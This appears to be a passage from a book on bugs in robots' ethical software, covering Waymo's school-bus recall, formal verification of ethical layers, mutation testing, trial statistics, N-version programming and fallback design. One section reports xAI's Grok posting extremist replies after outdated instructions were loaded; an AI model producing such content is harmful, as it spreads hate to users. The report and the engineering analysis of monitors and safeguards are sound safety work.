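In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, intended its driverless taxis to obey this law. In the autumn of 2025, officials in Austin began reporting taxis that did not, and by December they had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, the school district's lawyer wrote that one taxi had driven past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

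Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it had found a software problem that contributed to its taxis slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. This description doesn't specify whether the fault was a coding bug, a specification error or a perception error. For example, the software might have lost sight of the bus's signals, or a rule might have let the taxi leave after stopping once, as at an ordinary stop sign.

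The first repair did not solve the problem. Waymo had updated all the affected taxis by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The school district then told regulators that five more cases had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had made the changes. On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA of a formal recall covering the software of 3,067 vehicles.

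It happened again on 12 January 2026. This time the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the events in detail. At about 7:55 in the morning, a bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The sequence was as follows:

1. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
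2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The taxi sent a question to a Waymo employee in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The employee answered "No".
6. The taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The software had stopped the taxi correctly and then referred the decision to a person, as many designers recommend for difficult cases, but the person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, so the software could not compare the answer with what its cameras showed. Two separate questions would have let the software detect a contradiction.

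The software also treated a "No" as sufficient permission to go. Because a wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a minute's delay, a more cautious design would ask for a second opinion before driving on. An ethical layer that refers hard cases to a nurse or doctor has the same problem, so its designers have to specify what the robot does when the answer conflicts with its own evidence.

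In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the cases under investigation had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's taxis were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, so the comparison is fair, but one morning is too little evidence to show which is safer. A software fault can also affect the whole fleet at once.

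The investigation also covers the other cases in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported the preliminary findings on 3 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Grok's outdated instructions

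A system that follows written instructions can do similar damage if it is given the wrong version of them. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, posted antisemitic and other extremist messages on the social network X. xAI said that the language model had not changed, but that an update to the code supplying its instructions had brought back an old set. These instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts.

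A robot that follows a constitution receives its rules in the same way as Grok, although Grok has no body and could not injure anyone directly. Grok's instructions were complete but out of date, so checking that the whole constitution is present would not catch this fault. The software also needs to confirm that it has loaded the approved version.

### Coding errors and requirement errors

The Therac-25 is the most famous of these cases, but Leveson and Turner considered it unusual because it involved coding errors. In their experience, most accidents involving computers came from errors in the requirements, such as situations that nobody had thought to include. The Tempe case fits that description well, and the San Francisco case partly fits it.

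*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), by Joshua Garcia, Yang Feng and colleagues, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and sorted them into 13 causes. The two most common were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configuration, which covers mistakes in settings and in the files that specify how the parts of a program fit together. Configuration errors are a particular concern in an ethical layer because designers often keep the layer's weights, thresholds and rules in such files. The threshold of 2.0 that silenced Walter would be an error of this kind if the number came from a settings file.

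These results do not contradict Leveson and Turner, because the two samples differ. Accident investigations trace injuries back to their causes, while studies of repairs cover faults that programmers found and corrected, many of which never endangered anyone. Studies of repairs also miss any mistaken requirement that the developers still believe is right. For example, a study of repairs to Uber's code before March 2018 would have missed the software's failure to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, because nobody had yet repaired it.

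## Proving that the ethical code follows its rules

Testing covers only the situations that arise during the tests. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule in every situation its description of the world allows. Researchers have applied it to several ethical layers, usually through model checking, which automatically searches every possible run for one that breaks the rule.

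### Model checking with four runs

Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and, if she does not answer, reminds her once more. If she still does not answer, it calls a nurse. Another programmer then adds a rule that sends the robot to its charging dock if its battery is low after an unanswered first reminder. The designers want the robot to have this property:

```
always: if the patient never answers, the robot eventually calls a nurse
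```

The program controls neither the patient's answers nor the state of the battery. The model checker tries every possibility, which gives four runs:

1. Reminder, answer.
2. Reminder, no answer, low battery, return to dock.
3. Reminder, no answer, good battery, second reminder, answer.
4. Reminder, no answer, good battery, second reminder, no answer, call to nurse.

Run 2 breaks the property. The checker reports the run step by step as a counterexample, and the programmers can see that the robot should call the nurse before docking. If no run had broken the property, the completed search would have proved that the property holds. A tester who charged the robot every morning might never have found the fault.

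A model checker tries every order of events in the model, including rare ones. This makes it good at finding race conditions like the one in the Therac-25, which occurred when an operator typed quickly.

Engineers can search either a hand-written model of the program or the program itself. Searching the program itself removes the risk that the model is wrong. A tool called Java Pathfinder does this for Java programs. It runs the program, then returns to each point where something else could have happened and tries the alternatives.

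Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their co-workers use AJPF, an extended version of Java PathFinder. It works on programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions separately (BDI programs). Beliefs are the robot's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the ones it is currently pursuing. Because the program stores its beliefs explicitly, a property can refer to them, as in "whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger".

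### Checking an ethical layer on its own

A whole robot is usually too complicated to search, and the physical world has infinitely many positions. Researchers therefore check the ethical layer separately, in four steps:

1. Disconnect the layer from the sensors, simulator and motors, and connect it to a small test program.
2. Have the test program supply every combination of predicted outcomes.
3. State the property the layer should have.
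4. Search for a combination that makes the layer break it.

In 2015 Dennis and colleagues proved that their version of the consequence engine follows its rules, which protect humans first and the robot second. Their test program offered four actions, a1 to a4. Each action could have any, all or none of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for each action, and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions. Staging these in a laboratory, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 137 days.

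The main property was:

```
always: if the engine selects a1 and the human falls under a1,
        then the human also falls under a2, a3 and a4
```

AJPF found no violation, so the engine lets the human fall into the hole only if every other action would also let the human fall. Dennis and colleagues also proved that the engine selects an action that takes the robot into the hole only if each other action would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

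The short rule printed in 2014 could let the robot drive into the hole for no reason. A checker testing this second property would have reported that case as a counterexample.

The property about the human can be proved by hand. With the suggested scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision, an action scores 10 or 14 if she falls and 0 or 4 if she does not. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest human score. If she falls in one of those, no action scores below 10, so she would fall whichever action the robot took. This argument works for any number of actions, but it covers only the formula, while the model checker can also find mistakes in the code that implements it.

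Neither proof covers collisions with several people. The test program could report at most one human collision per action, so the search never reached the case in which the engine breaks the property by letting one person fall to avoid bumping into three. A builder who added more people to the model would have to repeat the search, and with the suggested scores the proof would fail.

### Why one human fell in 72% of runs

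Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine in a simulated grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes one did. But it proved that if the robot perceived that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human did not fall.

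The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never fell, but H2 fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. This happened although the engine obeyed its rules:

1. At the start, neither human was next to the hole, so the robot detected no danger. It could not reach its goal in one move, so it went to the far corner, the safe square closest to the goal.
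2. The humans then moved next to the hole, and the robot detected the danger.
3. When both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and H2. The robot would have fallen in before it could reach H2.
4. H2 would fall whatever the robot did, so the engine's rule allowed any of the actions that were otherwise equally good.

The proof covers how the engine chooses from the available actions, while the probability describes results, which also depend on where the robot is when the danger appears. The damaging decision was to move to the corner. The engine allowed that move because it harmed nobody at the time and the engine looked only one action ahead.

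The goal-seeking code chose the corner by measuring distances. Dennis and colleagues point out that the result would have been different if this code had picked at random from the safe squares equally close to the goal. The way the code broke ties therefore affected how often H2 fell, even though it contained no ethical rules.

The proof that reachable humans never fell also depended on the layout. If the robot had been able to reach both humans when both were in danger, it would have had to leave one at risk. That never happened in this grid because the hole always blocked the robot's way to H2. The same code might fail the check with different starting positions.

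### An aircraft that has to land somewhere

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a program for controlling an uncrewed aircraft in emergencies. It normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air, which its designers assume to be ethical. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan is not working, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the program picks the least bad plan.

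The program uses the four general principles introduced earlier, ranked by seriousness from harming people down to damaging property. A principle can apply differently in different phases of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore list specific concerns for each phase and number them by seriousness.

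In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The table shows its options, with higher numbers for more serious concerns. The original version had only the last three sites, and a later version added the empty field.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | 1st |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) | 2nd |
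| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 3rd |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) | 4th |

The program compares plans by the most serious concern that each puts at risk, and moves down the detailed list to break a tie. The road and the field with power lines both endanger infrastructure. At the next level, only the field endangers objects on the ground, so the program chooses the road. The four general principles alone did not determine this choice.

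Dennis and Fisher ran their search on the later version across all 16 combinations of available sites, including the one with nowhere to land. The search was a form of validation because it compared the program's choices with answers the designers had already judged to be right.

The original paper proved that the program followed its ranking in a different emergency, in which another aircraft approached head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft might still be on a collision course afterwards. The planner then offered three plans: a left turn, which breaks the right-turn rule; a return to base, which risks a collision; and an emergency landing, which risks a collision, damage on the ground and a breach of the low-flying rule. The checker let each plan succeed or fail, so it covered every order in which the program might try them. It proved four properties,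 each taking 21 to 25 seconds and involving 54 states of the model.

Proving the four properties showed that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. It did not show that the program always chose the best plan. For example, if the left turn has failed, a faulty program might choose the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans risk a mid-air collision, the most serious concern, so the program would satisfy all four properties even though the landing adds two further risks. Dennis and colleagues say that proving further properties of the same kind can establish that the program always picks the most ethical option.

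*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) later summarises the result as showing that the program violated a principle only if all the other options were worse. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) includes the important qualification that the program chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

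### Checking the ethical layer of a Nao robot

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues built a robot that walked in front of a second robot to keep it away from danger, with Asimov's laws as its test ethical code. They describe its controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They wrote the decision module in Python, in the BDI style, and a translator that converts it into a form AJPF can search. Checking the translated module is closer to checking the real robot than rewriting the engine in Java, as in the 2015 work, but the translator could contain mistakes.

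Dennis and Fisher explain that the test program offered the module two or three tasks and specified, for each law, which task in each pair was better or whether they were equal. Three tasks make three pairs, each with three possible results, so there are 3³ = 27 combinations for each law. AJPF confirmed that the module always followed Asimov's order of priority.

Some of the 27 combinations make no sense, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, which leaves no best task. Bremner and colleagues proved by hand that their method of comparing tasks cannot produce such a circle, but they assumed that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time. Ties could easily occur, because two tasks that have no effect on the human would leave the human equally far from danger. They leave removing this assumption to future work. The files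 they used for the AJPF check are in a public archive.

### The robot's beliefs and the real world

All these proofs are about what the robot does given its beliefs. If the robot believes a person is standing still when they are walking towards a hole, a proof cannot guarantee that it will save them. The car in Tempe never classified the woman in front of it as a pedestrian, so even a proof that it always avoided pedestrians it recognised would not have helped her.

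Bremner and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, but that a proof can show it acts for the right reasons. Engineers can then check the sensors and motor controls by other methods. A proof can also help after an accident. If it shows that the engine obeys its rules for every combination of predictions, investigators can concentrate on whether the predictions were wrong or the motors failed to carry out the engine's choice.

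A model can also differ from the robot in ways that change the result. The probability of 0.71875 applies to a robot that can cross the grid in one step. The 2014 robots moved slowly, and the outcome of each run depended on small differences in when and where they started. Dennis and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two sets of results to how crude the grid was.

More realistic models quickly become too large to search. With the four outcomes used in 2015, ten actions would give about 1.1 trillion (16¹⁰) combinations. The roughly 30 actions the 2014 robot considered would give more than 10³⁶. Dennis and colleagues left open whether the aircraft method would work for larger problems. Nallur wrote in 2020 that model checkers could not keep up with changing situations in real time.

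Running the checker before the robot goes into service keeps the search from slowing the robot down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends this approach for robots whose main decisions come from a BDI program. AJPF examines the same code that the robot will run. If an update changes the code or the rules, engineers need to run the search again.

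### Learned software and wrong rules

Learned software is much harder to prove correct because nobody has written down the rule it follows. According to Dennis and Fisher, proofs about such software give only probabilities and depend on strong assumptions, and formal proof of purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods. Nallur also warns that a robot that continues to learn in service might stop its governor from enforcing the rules.

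*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposes designing robots so that engineers can verify them. Components with explicit rules would make the main decisions, and learned software would do other work, such as recognising objects. If a small governor program checks a language model's plans, engineers could prove that the governor blocks every action it classifies as forbidden, but the proof would not ensure that the plans are sensible.

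Even a completely successful proof can be about the wrong rule, as in the smart home that correctly applied its principle and would not evacuate. The aircraft paper has a clearer example in another of its emergencies, where the uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a crewed aircraft is crossing ahead. The text ranks hitting the crewed aircraft as the most serious outcome, at 4, and damaging the uncrewed aircraft as the least serious, at 1. The code printed for this case reverses these numbers.

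Under the paper's definition, a program with the printed numbers would drive straight on towards the crewed aircraft, and a model checker could still prove that it followed its ranking. Dennis and colleagues report that their program turned left, away from both the crewed aircraft and a person on the ground, so the printed listing probably contains a mistake. The listing still shows how easily someone could prove that a program obeys a reversed policy.

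The paper's lists of concerns also conflict with its general principles. The principles rank damage to the aircraft as more serious than damage to property, while the lists for the runway and the landing rank it as less serious. The conflict does not change the choice in either case, and the designers may have had good reasons for it. But a proof that the program follows the list could not reveal the conflict.

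One way to find wrong rules is to check specific scenarios, as Dennis and Fisher did with the landing sites. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests another, which is to translate the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted.

### Fuzzy rules for a patient who refuses medicine

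Some ethical requirements use words such as "serious" that have no sharp boundary. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) expresses these requirements in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, an illness might be "severe" to a degree of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

In one example, a care robot's patient refuses a medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, works out the risk of harm and chooses one of three responses.

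| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept refusal | Accept refusal | Accept refusal |
| Medium | Accept refusal | Try again later | Try again now |
| High | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

Dyoub and Lisi convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from one circle to another as the rules take effect. They then list every arrangement of tokens that the rules can produce, which is similar to a model checker's search. This check reveals missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules, and the care robot's rules passed it.

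They then compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with experts in the field, and found two omissions. The robot did not consider the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and it had no rule for trying again later when the immediate risk was low but the long-term consequences were not. The first check could not have found these omissions because the rules were complete for the facts they used.

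After adding the missing parts, the researchers tested two cases from the reference model. Each rule has a certainty between 0 and 1. When a rule's conditions must all hold together, the robot multiplies the lowest of their truth values by the rule's certainty to get the truth value of the conclusion. In the first case, the truth values were 0.9 for "the illness is severe" and 0.8 for "the patient's mental condition is bad". The rule's certainty was 0.9, so the truth value of "high risk" was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the required 0.7.

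The second case failed. The illness was of medium severity (0.9), the patient's mental condition was good (0.8), and the long-term consequences were medium (0.8). "Try again later" should have scored above 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the rules still contained errors. By their formula, they should also have multiplied this result by the last rule's certainty, 0.8, which gives 0.51.

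The fault may lie in the reference model instead. Even if all three facts were completely true, the result would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the two rules involved each have a certainty of 0.8. The reference model uses the same two certainties, so it cannot pass its own test. A builder who trusted it could spend a long time looking for a mistake in the robot's rules. Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the risk calculation when they published the paper. They plan more complex cases and real-world experiments.

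### Which of Walter's errors a proof would catch

The errors in the shell-game robot Walter show how much depends on which code the proof includes and how engineers state the property. A suitable property would be:

```
always: if the woman is going to press the wrong button
        and some action would prevent it,
        then Walter carries out such an action
```

| Error | Would a proof catch it? |
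|---|---|
| Extra minus sign | Yes, if the search includes the code that calculates the scores |
| Walter's score used for the woman's | Yes, if the model varies their positions separately |
| Threshold of 2.0 | Yes with this property, but some other properties would miss it |
| Centimetres read as metres | No, unless the model includes the cameras' real output |
| Crash lets actions through | Only if the model includes missing positions and the code that handles the crash |

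A search that starts with finished scores would miss the extra minus sign, because the error happens before the search begins. The check of the Nao robot's module had a similar limit. The test program supplied the module with the better task under each law, so AJPF did not examine the code that calculated this from distances. The proof by hand covered the definition of the comparisons, but a programmer could still have implemented that definition with the wrong sign.

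The threshold of 2.0 prevents Walter's ethical layer from ever acting. Suppose the engineers had copied the style of the 2015 property and required that the layer impose an action that makes the woman lose only if every other action would too. A layer that never imposes an action satisfies this requirement, so engineers also need a property that requires the robot to help when it can.

The error in units is difficult to catch because whoever writes the model is likely to assume, as the programmer did, that distances are in metres. Even a model that includes the cameras' real output might miss the error if it always places the woman exactly on one button or the other. Her distance from the wrong button is then either zero or large, and Walter makes the right choice whichever unit is used. The model also needs to include positions slightly off a button.

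In the crash example, the fault is in the code around the ethical layer, which carries out the planned action if the layer fails. A search of the layer alone would miss that code, and a test program that always supplied the woman's position would never trigger the crash. To find the fault, the engineers would have to include the surrounding code in the search, allow the woman's position to be missing, and specify that Walter must never carry out an action the layer has not checked.

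## Testing the robot and limiting the harm of remaining bugs

Tests can cover parts of the robot that a proof usually leaves out, such as the cameras, the motors and the code that connects them to the ethical layer. Neither testing nor proof finds every bug, so builders also need protections that work while the robot is in use.

Robot makers often test too little. *RoboDx* (2026), which covers fault diagnosis in robot software, cites research showing that the control software in shared collections of robot code gets only superficial testing. Developers also report that simulation is hard to use for testing.

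### From scenarios to the real robot

Testing starts with scenarios whose right answers people have agreed on in advance, like those for the hospital delivery robot. For Walter, the robot that helps a woman win a shell game, four scenarios would be a reasonable start:

| Test | Situation | What Walter should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The woman is heading for the exact centre of the wrong button | Point to the correct button |
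| B | She is heading for the correct button | Nothing |
| C | She is going to stop 10 cm from the centre of the wrong button | Point to the correct button |
| D | Someone is blocking the camera's view of her | Take no unchecked action, and report the fault |

Testers run the scenarios in simulation first, where they can repeat each one from thousands of starting positions without hurting anyone. They can also use property-based testing, in which a program generates random inputs and checks that the robot follows a general rule on each, so nobody has to work out the right action for every position. The rule can be the same property that engineers would use in a proof.

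The testers still have to choose what to vary. Random starting positions alone will never produce test C.

*Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (Gonçalves dos Santos, Hallé and Petrillo, 2025) points out that even a realistic simulator cannot fully reproduce worn parts or sensors that drift out of calibration. A simulator can also hide a unit error if its camera reports metres and the real one reports centimetres.

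Trials on the real robot therefore come last, with a dummy or a second robot in place of the person. When a trial fails, the testers should add that situation to the list and repeat the earlier tests on the corrected software, because a repair can introduce a new bug.

### Which test exposes each of Walter's errors

The table applies the four tests to the errors introduced earlier. "Fail" means that the test exposes the error.

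| Error | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra minus sign | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Walter's score used for the woman's | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Threshold of 2.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Centimetres read as metres | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Crash lets actions through | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The threshold of 2.0 disables the ethical layer, but Walter still passes test B because the right response there is to do nothing. A disabled layer passes any test in which nobody is in danger and the robot's ordinary plan is acceptable. If 95 of 100 scenarios are like that, a layer that never acts scores 95%.

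Testers can check for this by running every scenario with the ethical layer switched off. If the robot still passes a test, passing that test is not evidence that the layer helps anyone. Testers should also report the results for dangerous and harmless scenarios separately. The harmless scenarios are still needed to detect whether the layer interferes when it should not.

### Mutation testing

Walter's five errors are known, but testers also need to know how well their tests would detect errors that nobody has thought of. They can estimate this by inserting errors on purpose, which is called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` turned into `<`. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill.

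The five faulty versions of Walter are mutants made by hand, so the table above gives the scores directly:

| Tests used | Mutants killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| A and B | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| A, B and C | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| A, B, C and D | 5 of 5 | 100% |

According to Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues, software testers usually consider a score above 80% good and one above 90% exceptional. Tests A to C would put Walter on the edge of "good", even though the surviving mutant lets the robot act without any ethical check. Builders of an ethical layer should examine every surviving mutant instead of aiming for a percentage.

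Some mutants survive because the change makes no practical difference. Changing `>` to `>=` in the line that holds Walter's threshold matters only when the best and worst scores differ by exactly 0.2, which almost never happens. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and someone has to identify them by hand.

Ordinary mutation tools create many useless mutants of robot programs. Changing a turn from 90 degrees to 91 may still put a box in the same place, and other changes would have the arm put the box below the floor. Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues therefore designed changes that resemble likely mistakes in robotics. Their mutants turn right instead of left, skip or repeat a command, reverse the sign of a measured distance, or add noise to a sensor reading.

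Researchers made 26 faulty copies, or mutants, of a program for a simulated arm that picks up a box and puts it down elsewhere, and ran the tests on each mutant five times. The text of their paper gives mutation scores of 77% to 81%, but the results table gives 85% to 92%, so the tests missed between two and six mutants in each round, depending on which figures are right. The researchers did not check whether tests with higher scores find more real faults in robots, although studies of other software have found that mutants represent real faults well.

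Builders of an ethical layer could add their own mutations, such as multiplying a distance by 100, swapping two people's positions or deleting the latest camera reading. But mutation testing, like a proof, will not reveal that a requirement is wrong.

### What a number of trials can prove

A robot that passes every trial may still have a fault that the trials happened to miss. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is:

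(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

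The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). At one minute each, three billion trials would take about 5,700 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical methods alone cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

Testing can support less extreme claims. The ethical layer in the imaginary fleet of 1,000 robots worked in 90% of emergencies and caused a wrong action in one out of every 100,000 ordinary decisions. Testers could support the 90% figure with 29 staged rescues if all of them succeeded. To show that wrong actions are no more common than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 ordinary decisions without a wrong action. They could collect these safely by running the layer on working robots with its output disconnected and recording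 what it would have done. Thirty robots making 100 decisions a day would take 100 days.

A small number of trials leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. In the 33 runs with two proxy humans, the 2014 robot lost both 14 times, or 42% of the time. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate such ranges, gives a 95% range of about 27% to 59% for the true rate. This range is narrow enough to show that the robot was unreliable, but too wide to judge a small improvement. If a new version lost both in 10 of 33 runs, its range would be about 17% to 47%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

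Each failure also increases the number of trials required. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

Testers need to choose the number of trials before they start. Suppose they plan 45 trials, see one failure and continue to 77, hoping to see no more. A robot that really fails 5% of the time can then pass with either no failures in 45 trials or one failure in 77, which raises its chance of passing from 10% to nearly 15%. Some statistical methods let testers look at the results as they arrive, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one that needs only a modest number of extra runs.

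All these figures assume independent trials. If a simulator starts 3,000 runs from identical positions and gives 3,000 identical results, testers learn no more than they would from one run. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection by laser sensors, treats the rule of three as a minimum that may not be enough.

The trials must also resemble the robot's real work, or they will miss faults like the 2014 robot's dithering. Strictly speaking, any change to the code restarts the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested a different program.

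### Independent monitors

Even 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in 1,000, so builders have to limit the harm a failure can do. One way is to add an independent monitor, a small program or circuit that can override any command that breaks one of a few limits, such as a maximum speed near people. The protective circuits in the Therac-20 did this job. The monitor needs its own sensors, because if it relied on Walter's camera code, the error in units would affect it too.

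A monitor that looks only for dangerous commands will not detect a disabled ethical layer, because it sends no commands. Builders can have the monitor test the layer each morning by disconnecting the motors, giving the layer made-up positions for a person in danger, and checking that it selects an action that would help. The first test would detect the problem with Walter's threshold of 2.0.

### Separately written programs that fail together

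Another protection is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The robot runs all the versions and follows the majority. If each of three versions failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

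Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some errors were ordinary slips. In one function call, a programmer typed `y[i]` where `y[j]` was needed, much as Walter's programmer might type Walter's position for the woman's. The slip made that version fail on only 1,297 of the million inputs, so it had about a 77% chance of getting past 200 random tests. A majority vote would usually correct an error like this.

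The shared errors came from similar misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested.

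Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. They advised against using it in systems that could endanger lives until there was more evidence. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

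*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which can be smaller. Using a different AI system or language did not remove the problem.

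Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst group of three, however, failed 419 times per million.

For an ethical layer, voting would protect against one team's reversed sign, but not against a wrong specification that every team follows. Knight and Leveson mention a project whose engineers compared two independently written specifications and repaired the faults before anyone wrote the programs. Builders of a care robot could similarly ask nurses and designers to write the rules separately, then examine every scenario in which the two sets disagree.

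### Blocking by default and choosing a fallback

In the faulty version of Walter, a crash in the ethical layer let the planned action through. A safer program starts with the fallback and replaces it only if the layer returns an answer in time:

```
action = fallback
try:
    action = ethical_layer(planned_action, time_limit=0.5)
except:
    report_fault()
```

If the layer crashes, lacks the woman's position or takes longer than half a second, the robot carries out the fallback. The time limit matters because a program can get stuck without crashing.

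The fallback is often to stop, but stopping is not always safe. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that compare the results of two programs. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turn red if the results differ, so trains stop. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so if the programs controlling the Airbus A310's wing flaps and slats produce different results, that control system disconnects itself, and backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land.

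Robots also need fallbacks that suit their situation. The table gives some illustrations.

| Situation | Problem with a simple stop | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot is in front of a fire exit | It blocks the way out | Move slowly to the nearest wall, then stop |
| A care robot is lifting a patient | It leaves her in the air | Lower her onto the bed, then call a nurse |
| A medicine robot gets no answer from a patient | Nobody learns that she may be ill | Call a nurse |
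| A driverless taxi has a fault on a fast road | Another vehicle may hit it | Pull over |
| A driverless taxi has just hit someone | None, unless staying puts people in more danger | Stay still until it has located everyone nearby |

Pulling over is sensible in the fourth row, but the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road when it pulled over after a collision. The robot therefore has to choose between fallbacks, and the code that makes this choice can also contain bugs. Designers should make the choice depend on as little software as possible. A taxi that has lost its cameras, for instance, needs a way to slow down without them. Designers should also write the fallbacks into the specification and test them, as test D does for Walter.

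### Staged updates and the ethical black box

Manufacturers can reduce the damage from a faulty update by repeating all the tests on the new version, sending it to a few robots first, and waiting before they update the rest. The tests should include the scenario that prompted the update, since Waymo's first repair did not stop its taxis from passing school buses.

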